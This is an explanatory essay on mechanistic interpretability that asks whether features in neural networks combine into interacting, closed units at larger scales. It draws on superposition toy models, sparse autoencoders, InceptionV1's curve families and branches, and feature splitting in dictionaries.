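# Whether the concepts in a neural network form interacting units at several scales

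## What it would mean for concepts to be units at several scales

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one simple part, the neuron. Engineers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect. Training then sets the strengths of the connections through many small adjustments that bring the network's outputs closer to a large body of examples. Nobody specifies the concepts that the network uses. An image classifier, for example, ends up with parts that respond to wheels or to dogs' heads. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find such parts and work out what they do.

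Much of this field treats a learned concept as something like a neuron, a quantity that rises and falls and pushes other quantities up or down. If that is correct, small concepts might also combine into larger units, and the larger units might follow laws that one can state without referring to the small ones, much as an engineer can reason about the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Such laws would be useful because large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more concepts, too many for anyone to study one at a time. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that the concepts would turn out to have an organisation of their own, so that researchers could repeat, one level up, the simplification that took them from raw activity to concepts, but he called the idea extremely speculative.

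### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. They form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

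Transformers, the design behind current language models, add a shared vector called the residual stream. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector x. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with blocks of ordinary neurons known as MLP layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back:

x_next = x + layer(x)

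Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that only add to a shared residual stream, so an early layer can leave information there for a much later one. *Talking Heads* found this in two language models, where layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

### Features and superposition

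In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of a network, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. When features with directions W₁, W₂, … are active with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

A feature is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as easily as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical pattern that people have no word for. They worked with the third definition, that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate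 a neuron to. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It also makes every concept a neuron by definition, though perhaps only in a hypothetical network.

In the networks people build, concepts match neurons poorly. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

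Superposition is the hypothesis that a network holds far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, activity in one feature registers faintly as activity in others, which is called interference.

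The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. The network stores the features as h = x₁ − x₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the network recovers both values exactly. If both have the value 1, then h = 0 and both are read back as 0. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, independently of the other, exactly one is active in 18% of cases and both in 1%, so the scheme rarely fails. This is why superposition depends on sparsity, the condition that most features are off most of the time.

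Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such schemes by itself. They generated artificial inputs in which each of n features was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the n values into m dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training reduced a loss, which was the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when the features were dense, and it placed them at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never reduces its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions.

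The same researchers also studied computation as well as storage. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 input features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations, with many neurons each helping to compute several features.

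Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that the networks in practical use may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would represent the same features with one neuron for each, most of its neurons would be silent at any moment, and its features would not interfere with one another. The actual network would be a compressed version of it, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes it the same way. On this view, concepts are neurons in the larger network, with weights between them, and they share the actual network's neurons.

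The evidence for superposition is narrower than the hypothesis. Experiments show that training can produce it in tiny networks, on artificial features whose sparsity the experimenters chose. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and in 2026 researchers were still disputing how much superposition language models contain. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues prove this with an example in which a single neuron either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different next token. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

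Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns a single scale. Going from neurons to features produces *more* variables, because the imagined network is larger than the real one. The toy models provide little evidence about whether those features then combine into fewer, coarser units.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If features lie along directions that nobody knows in advance, researchers need a way to search for them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x of length n into a much longer vector f of m feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

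f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

whose first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second term adds up the feature strengths, so it favours explanations in which few features are active, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. He and colleagues' own autoencoders use a variant that penalises the number of active features and ignores their size.

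The units this method finds depend partly on the dictionary size, m, which the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and a bigger dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. The loss also has no term for what the rest of the network does with a feature, so an autoencoder can do its own task perfectly and still return directions that later layers never use separately. Because a feature's effects on the output played no part in finding it, Bricken and colleagues used those effects as an independent check. They took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

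A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 in which a car detector takes input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. The sign and size of each weight then have a meaning, and the description can be tested by editing the weights, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changes. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses it for any structured collection of components that together carry out a recognisable part of a computation. These components can include attention heads, which are the separate units of an attention layer.

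### Depth, generality and aggregation

People often call some concepts in a network "low-level" and others "high-level". These terms can refer to three different orderings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Depth in a neural network is the order of computation. In an image classifier, edge detectors feed curve detectors, which feed wheel detectors, which feed a car detector. An edge detector is an input to a curve detector, not a part or a kind of one. The two are separate variables with their own values.

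A feature's generality depends on which things it covers. Every corgi is a dog and every dog is an animal, so a feature for animals should be active whenever a feature for corgis is. The features for corgis, dogs and animals need not cause one another, and all three could be in the same layer.

Aggregation combines features into groups and groups into modules. A group's value is some function of its members' values, such as their sum. The members need not be similar. Features for wheels, windows and road surfaces might form a group because they act together on later layers, even though none is a kind of any other and all are at the same depth. Aggregation is the only one of the orderings in which fewer variables represent many, so a claim that concepts form units at several *scales* is a claim about aggregation.

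The orderings are easy to mix up because they tend to coincide in familiar examples. Olah points to one such trap in image classifiers, which have dog-head detectors in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. A weighted sum of the earlier detectors predicts very well whether a dog's head is present, so a researcher who fits a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input) will find a "dog-head detector" one layer too early. The probe has found an aggregate of several features, and the single dog-head feature appears only in the next layer. Aggregates can also be mistaken for more general features. The sum of the features for corgis, poodles and every other breed will rise for any dog, even if the network has no feature for dogs and never treats the breeds alike.

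### Four tests

Four properties help to decide whether a group of features is a unit of the network's computation rather than an arbitrary set that someone has named. The group should be readable, interacting, closed and, in the most ambitious version of the idea, self-similar.

A unit is *readable* if someone can describe its role and evidence supports the description. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description of the inputs that activate a feature, a matching description of its effects on later layers, and evidence that the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The last requirement is needed because a selection of attractive examples can leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

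Units are *interacting* if they affect one another by a stable rule. Correlation isn't enough to show this, since the same inputs can excite two features that don't affect each other. Researchers have to intervene, for example by switching a unit off (ablation) or turning it up, and check whether other units change as the rule predicts. The rule should also hold across inputs. If feature A excites feature B in one sentence and suppresses it in the next, and nothing explains the difference, the pair doesn't follow a stable rule.

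*Closure* means that the coarse units suffice to predict one another. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, illustrate it with a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The new value of c depends on a and b, and on nothing further about the transistors that store them. In their formal version, X is a detailed process and Z is a coarse description calculated from it. Z is closed when its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

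I(Z_past ; Z_future) = I(X_past ; Z_future)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a network, successive layers can take the place of moments in time. Closure on its own comes cheap. A description that assigns the same number to every state is perfectly closed, and Rosas and colleagues note that a component of pure random noise passes too, though it computes nothing. A closed unit becomes interesting only when it also does something to other units.

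Units are *self-similar* across scales if the rule by which they interact has the same form at each scale. For a neural network, the obvious candidate is the neuron's own rule. A group of features would respond to a weighted sum of other groups, passed through a nonlinear function, and groups of groups would interact in the same way. Physicists study such systems with renormalisation, which repeatedly replaces fine variables with coarser ones and tracks how the laws change. The term "self-similarity" is also used more loosely. *Self-similarity Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a score for self-similarity in networks of hidden-layer features and found that the score fell during training across a range of models. This is evidence against self-similar interaction only to the extent that the score measures the rule by which units interact and not just the pattern of their connections.

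A hierarchy can be readable, interacting and closed without being self-similar. Ordinary software is an example. The variables a, b and c have clear roles, affect one another by a fixed rule, and can be described without reference to the hardware. That rule is addition, while the transistors follow the physics of currents and voltages. The lack of self-similarity means only that each level needs its own theory, and that knowing one level is not enough to know the laws of the next.

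### A unit with two inputs

Closure is the most demanding of these properties to check, and two features are enough to show why. Let features a₁ and a₂ form a group with the value A = a₁ + a₂, and let them feed a neuron

y = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ − 1)

Does A tell us what y will be? It depends on the weights. Each row below has A = 2.

| (a₁, a₂) | y when w = (1, 1) | y when w = (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
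| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the neuron computes ReLU(A − 1). The output doesn't depend on how the total divides between the two features, so A is a good coarse unit. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the same total gives three different outputs, so A is not a unit for this neuron, even if the grouping looks natural to a person. Weights of 1.05 and 0.95 are an intermediate case. They give 1.1, 1 and 0.9, so A predicts y with a small error that is tolerable for many purposes.

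The problem is difficult to detect when a₁ and a₂ are always equal in the data. Each is then A/2, so with the weights still at 1.5 and 0.5, the neuron's total input is 0.75A + 0.25A − 1, or A − 1. On every example in the data, y = ReLU(A − 1), exactly as with equal weights. This formula fails if someone sets a₁ to 2 and a₂ to 0, because it predicts that y is 1 when y is actually 2.

Some interventions would also miss the failure. Switching off the whole group sets both features to zero, so y is 0 under either pair of weights. Doubling the group from (1, 1) to (2, 2) gives y = 3 under either pair. An experimenter who only removes or scales the group as a whole therefore cannot tell whether it is closed. Testing that requires changing the proportions inside the group while holding the total fixed.

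Medical researchers had the same difficulty with cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that they once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that a higher total increased disease, and others found that it reduced disease. The total is the sum of two main kinds, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so a diet that raises the total can increase or reduce disease depending on which kind it raises. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) uses Spirtes and Scheines's term "ambiguous intervention" for setting such a total, because doing so doesn't specify which component to change.

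Rubenstein and colleagues turned the lesson into a definition of when a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. The modeller chooses a function that converts the detailed model's variables into coarse ones. The models are consistent if intervening on the fine variables and then converting the result always gives the same answer as intervening directly on the coarse variables in the coarse model. The definition also requires the modeller to list the allowed interventions. In the two-input example, if nothing in the world or the laboratory can ever move a₁ without moving a₂ equally, A is a consistent unit even with unequal weights. Closure is therefore always relative to a set of interventions, and a claim of closure is incomplete until that set is stated. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues, more pessimistically, that everyday causal talk often concerns coarse variables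 for which even a weak consistency condition is hard to find.

Rosas and colleagues prove that predictive closure and their version of causal closure are equivalent. This is consistent with the example because their result supports claims about interventions only if the detailed system is fully observed, so that the probabilities measured in the data still hold when someone intervenes. Data in which a₁ always equals a₂ contain no information about unequal values. Their theory also separates groupings that work because of the system's own transition rules from groupings that work only for particular starting conditions. A works because of the transition rules when the weights are equal, but depends on the starting conditions when the weights are unequal and the inputs are matched.

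The researcher may not have a choice of unit, however, if training has merged two features into one. Elhage and colleagues gave their toy models pairs of features that always appeared together, with too little room to represent both. The models stored a single direction, (a₁ + a₂)/√2, and discarded the difference between the two. The aggregate is then the only variable left, so no later layer can read a₁ and a₂ separately. By contrast, a₁ and a₂ both survive as inputs to the neuron with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which treats them differently. The same correlation in the data can therefore accompany either a real coarse unit or an apparent one, and researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it is.

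The example also shows self-similarity when the weights are equal, because the coarse rule y = ReLU(A − 1) is itself a neuron with A as its input. Grouping does not always preserve the form of the law in this way. Suppose A feeds three neurons whose outputs are combined into a coarse output B = ReLU(A) − 2ReLU(A − 1) + ReLU(A − 2). For A = 0, 1, 2 and 3, B equals 0, 1, 0 and 0. The pair is closed because A completely determines B, and B has a readable role because it indicates that the total is close to 1. But B rises and then falls as A grows, which no single ReLU neuron with A as its input can do.

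## Neurons, families and branches in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories. It learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories include about a hundred kinds of dog. The network has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for people to examine one by one. Researchers set out to do this in the Circuits thread, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill from 2020. The articles trace circuits weight by weight. They also report structures larger than a circuit, so InceptionV1 is a good first case.

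InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, for example five by five, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given relative position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

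### From curves to a dog's head

An early layer called mixed3b contains neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Ten of them respond to the same curve, each at a different angle. Each gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before, and Olah and colleagues could read from the weights how these inputs combine. If the simpler detector has the same orientation as the later one, the grid of weights between them has strong positive values along an arc and small negative or zero values around it. The later neuron is therefore most active when short stretches of curve line up along that arc. If the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the neuron.

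Several kinds of evidence indicate that these neurons detect curves. The researchers synthesised images to excite individual neurons as much as possible, and these images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector's activity faded and the next one in the series responded instead. They also set all the weights by hand, following their own description of the algorithm, and the hand-made neurons behaved much like the trained ones. This test is the most convincing, because a description that left out something important would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. However, many smaller weights remained unexplained, and the researchers could not rule out that a rare second kind of image also excites these neurons.

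Later layers combine curves into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Voss and colleagues (2021) note in *Branch Specialization* that many of the detectors for eyes and fur share components with the curve detectors. Eyes, fur and snouts then combine into heads, through a circuit that spans four layers. For three layers the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other at each step. A neuron for "head with neck" responds to the head only on the correct side. Finally, a dog-head detector receives positive weights from both pathways. Its two grids of weights extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

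A simplified version ignores position. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L′ = ReLU(L − R),  R′ = ReLU(R − L),  head = L′ + R′

If only one of L and R is 1, the output is 1. If both are 1, they cancel and the output is 0. Olah and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The real circuit is messier, because some parts of a head also reach the final detector by more direct routes. The researchers inferred the circuit from its weights and left testing it by editing those weights for later, so the evidence is weaker than for the curve detectors.

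### Families with symmetric weights

The ten curve detectors form a family, a set of neurons that respond to transformed versions of one pattern. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe such families with a term from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

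Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activities at some position, and g is a rotation of 36 degrees. Rotating the image by g shifts every entry in the list by one place, though only approximately in InceptionV1.

Many families in the early layers vary in orientation. Others vary in colour or size, and in the middle layers many neurons come in mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing snouts. A few families vary in less geometrical ways, such as by the length of the dog snout they detect.

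The weights between families have the same symmetry. If T is a transformation such as a rotation, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight from one curve detector to another depends on the difference between their orientations, not on either orientation alone. Two families of ten neurons have a hundred connections between them, but if the pattern were perfectly regular, ten grids of weights would be enough to describe them all, with each grid rotated to match the neurons it connects.

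The same rule can also recur at different sizes. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector, and two layers later, large curve detectors feed a large circle detector through the same general pattern of weights. This resembles self-similarity, but scale here means the size of the pattern in the photograph. The large circle detector does not get its input from groups of small circle detectors, so the repetition is not evidence about how groups of units interact.

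The researchers may have seen families because they were looking for them. They chose some of their examples for clean weights and even spacing, and they acknowledge that some families have missing members. As a check, they trained another network in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of several families in InceptionV1, including those for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur.

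There is also a mathematical reason to expect families. A network is equivariant if transforming its input always transforms its output correspondingly. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that, for such a network, some choice of weights produces the same function with every layer equivariant, provided that the function determines the weights in a suitable sense. InceptionV1 can be only roughly equivariant. Mirrored pairs may persist into deeper layers than rotated families because a mirrored photograph of a dog looks ordinary, whereas an upside-down one is unusual.

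### Branches and the question of organs

The neurons in a family all do nearly the same job. Voss and colleagues asked whether networks also have larger parts comparable to a heart, a respiratory system or a region of the brain, and Olah discussed the question in *Interpretability Dreams*. The main evidence comes from networks whose designers split some layers into branches, and information cannot pass between the branches until they rejoin.

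InceptionV1 has nine blocks of layers, each with four branches. In the layer mixed3b, one branch has 96 of the 480 neurons but contains all 30 curve-related features. If features were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contains all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. The probability of this happening at random is less than 1 in 10⁸.

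These branches also have larger grids of weights than their neighbours, which might suit them to certain patterns. Voss and colleagues argue that the two layers have similar features, and that grid size alone cannot explain why curves gather in the large-grid branch of one layer while colour gathers in the large-grid branch of the other. They suspect a feedback loop during training. If the first half of a branch happens to have a few curve detectors, the second half can more easily learn features that use curves. Those features then encourage more curve detectors to form in the first half.

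Because the designers put the branches there, it matters whether the grouping also exists without them. The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between these layers and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated neurons for colour from neurons for black and white. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would divide by detail as well as by colour, and a small network with four branches did roughly that. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) found more generally that trained networks divide more easily than randomly initialised ones into groups of neurons that are strongly connected within each group and weakly connected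 between groups.

Olah counted the families and the result from the unbranched layers as real evidence of large-scale organisation. He found the result about branches less satisfying because it requires built-in branches and doesn't hold in later layers, which he thought was probably due to superposition. For language models he had only a few hints, such as neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language. He hoped that these models contain a map of related features, which would appear once researchers had undone superposition.

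### The car detector and the dog neurons

Superposition entered this line of research through InceptionV1. The layer mixed4c contains the car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the one in mixed4c feeds neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that mixing the features this way saved neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could recover the car from its particular combination of dog neurons. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before the mixing, the mixing appeared to serve a purpose.

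If this is correct, some later neuron should have weights that match the combination, so that it responds to cars and ignores ordinary dogs. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that there is no such neuron, and withdrew the earlier interpretation. He and Olah had found the circuit in 2019. It was the only one of its kind that they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other example published since.

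The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team traced the dog neurons' circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as the front of a car or the face of a dog. Later circuits separate the cars from the dogs. The older interpretation, that the neurons detect dogs, came partly from synthesised images. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, and the procedure that searched for the image that most excited a neuron tended to drift towards dogs and stay there.

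Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The 2020 article explicitly denied that the neuron detected anything the two have in common, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Fox faces and V-shaped flames or jets of water excite it too, while round shapes suppress it. "V shape" is a better description than a list of objects because it covers things that are neither cats nor cars. But it is broad enough to fit many photographs, so the most useful tests would be cat faces without the V and V shapes without any object.

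These corrections remove the best-known examples of superposition in a trained image classifier, but they do not affect the toy models, where superposition follows from known features and a known loss.

### What happened when the network was retrained

Olah and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, and superposition had been the leading explanation. Cammarata now blames design problems that kept the deep layers from learning well, and crude tools that made the result look worse. To test this, he trained a similarly sized version with a modern design on the same data, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were "easily interpretable". DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the design as ConvNeXt, which has a residual stream like a transformer's.

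Researchers judge each neuron largely from pictures. They look at the photographs that excite it most and at synthesised images, and try to name what these have in common. Cammarata's team changed this method by keeping the synthesis closer to the way real photographs activate the network and by also examining what suppresses each neuron. The essay's summary gives no scoring rule for the 99–100% figure, so the figure depends on what the examiners accepted as a clear description.

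Other research supports such judgements in part but also gives reasons for caution. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that single neurons in image networks are significantly easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Robinson (2025) made a similar comparison and found specialised neurons in some vision models but not in all. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, show that a neuron's strongest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. A neuron can therefore seem clear from the photographs that activate it most, even though much of its effect comes from its response to other images. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers, easily interpreted ones such as "cat neurons" mattered no more than confusing ones.

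Cammarata trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. A small network has one neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one instead has many neurons for specific cars. He sees this as part of a more general process in which neurons extend from one thing to related things. He argues that if the small networks had used superposition, their neurons would have combined unrelated things.

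In a more extreme test, he cut mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so no information can go around it. He reports that all ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others covered round shapes. The result is not decisive evidence against superposition, because the toy models also kept a few features separate and dropped the rest, unless the features were sparse. Curves and round shapes are common in photographs, so even someone who believes in superposition might expect clean neurons here. A layer can also be clean because it has discarded information, and the classifier's accuracy would help to show whether that happened.

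Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026). That seems too harsh for the vision results, which include a correction to a specific circuit and networks that other people can inspect.

### Do families and branches act as units?

A family is a unit in the sense of the four tests only if later neurons respond to the family as a whole. A small calculation shows why symmetric weights do not guarantee this. Take four curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and ignore position. Each neuron in the next family is excited by its own orientation and inhibited by the opposite one:

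b₀ = ReLU(a₀ − a₁₈₀), and likewise for the other three

| Activity at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Total in first family | Total in next family |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (½, 0, ½, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The first family's total predicts the next family's total when only one orientation is active, but not when two opposite orientations are active together. The total is therefore not closed under interventions that mix opposite orientations. The same is true of the left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

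Curve detectors feed both circle detectors and detectors for evolutes, a different arrangement of curves. Later neurons can distinguish the two arrangements only because they receive information about which curve is where, which a total over the family discards. The symmetry lets one rule replace many separate weights, but predicting the next layer still requires tracking each member of the family as a separate variable.

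However, the grouping has a basis in the network and is not only an observer's interpretation. When only ten neurons were available, training merged the curve detectors for different angles into one, so the family corresponds to a distinction that can be lost when there are too few neurons.

The case for branches as units is weaker. Voss and colleagues show where features sit and which neurons have strong connections. Their analysis of InceptionV1's unbranched layers discards the signs of the weights, so it cannot distinguish excitation from inhibition or reveal a rule by which one group affects another. To show that a group is like an organ, one would have to change its activity and find that a few summary values predict the effects on other groups. Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good place to try this, because large-scale groups might be easier to find in them if bad design,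 rather than superposition, obscured InceptionV1's later layers.

Researchers have also used automated methods to look for interacting concepts in other vision models. *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) groups activity in several layers into concepts without using labels, and estimates how strongly each concept contributes to concepts in later layers. Its diagrams show simple concepts combining into more complex ones. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from a particular image and assembles several circuits of neurons, each for one concept in the image. It links neurons only if they depend on one another and respond to related things, so the circuits are coherent partly because the method selects for coherence.

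The car neurons offer a cleaner test. A small network has one variable for cars and a large network has many, but this comparison doesn't show whether the large network ever uses its car neurons as a group. To find out, a researcher could lower the activity of one car neuron, raise another by the same amount, and see whether neurons in later layers respond as before. Some should respond differently, since the network presumably learned separate car neurons to tell the cars apart. A later neuron that only separates vehicles from animals might respond only to the car neurons' total activity. For that neuron, "car" would be a coarse unit even though no single neuron represents it.

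## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

A larger sparse autoencoder tends to have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, even when both are trained on the same network. Researchers call this feature splitting. Similarly, Cammarata's larger image classifiers had many car neurons in place of one. If splitting eventually stops, a network has smallest features from which larger units could form; otherwise, no dictionary size gives the network's basic parts.

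### Splitting in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues tracked splitting in their one-layer transformer across dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. In one example, the smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That feature was active on every token of base64 strings. The middle dictionary had three features that together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third, which was harder to identify, fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers worked this out after noticing that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The largest dictionary had many more base64 features.

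The letter and digit features raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature raises the probability of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which usually merges two digits in a row into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The single broad feature is therefore a good coarse variable for most predictions, because it hardly matters which of the two features is active. It is only approximately closed, because the difference does matter for predicting digits.

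The smallest dictionary had three features for technical writing, which both split and merged as the dictionary grew, so splitting does not always form a simple tree. The finer features also made more specific predictions. A general feature for "the" in mathematical prose predicted words such as "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower one for machine learning predicted "dataset" and "classifier".

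The researchers conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. They also allowed that the correct number of features may not be well defined, for instance if some concepts vary continuously. They were puzzled to find hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the autoencoder fusing them because its loss favours having few active features. Or the model itself might represent "the" in physics as a distinct unit, which would let it make more precise predictions. They thought the second explanation was at least partly right.

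Whether there is a basic stock of features also matters to philosophers of language. If there were one, the meaning of "king" might be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the rival view that language models capture a word's meaning through its relations to other words, and argues that the discovery of features doesn't refute this view, provided that the features are countable.

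### Features linked through the text

Features in a one-layer model cannot act on one another directly, but they can through the text the model generates. A feature raises the probability of certain tokens, and if the model produces one of them, that token activates a feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compare the resulting systems to finite-state automata, machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

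The simplest system has one state. The base64 feature makes tokens such as "Qg" more likely, and these tokens activate the feature again. A system with two states produces names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with one feature active on the capitals and another on the underscores. Tamil characters also need two states, because the model usually receives each character as a pair of tokens. Chinese is more complicated because some characters are a single token and others are split. One feature fires on complete characters and on the last part of split ones, because the same tokens can follow both. Another fires on the first part of split characters. Four features are enough for a simple model of HTML.

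These are interacting units in a weak sense. The features follow one another because the model learned to predict text in which certain tokens follow others, not because it learned the features to work together. The automata are also incomplete at the scale where they look simple. The HTML system leaves out what happens after a token such as "href", which begins a link. In a larger dictionary, its features split and the system has many more states.

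### Swapping features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Most of their experiments used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

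Their method, called stitching, takes a feature from a larger dictionary and adds it to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs the model's activations better, the feature carried information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They treated a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Otherwise they swapped it in for the similar features.

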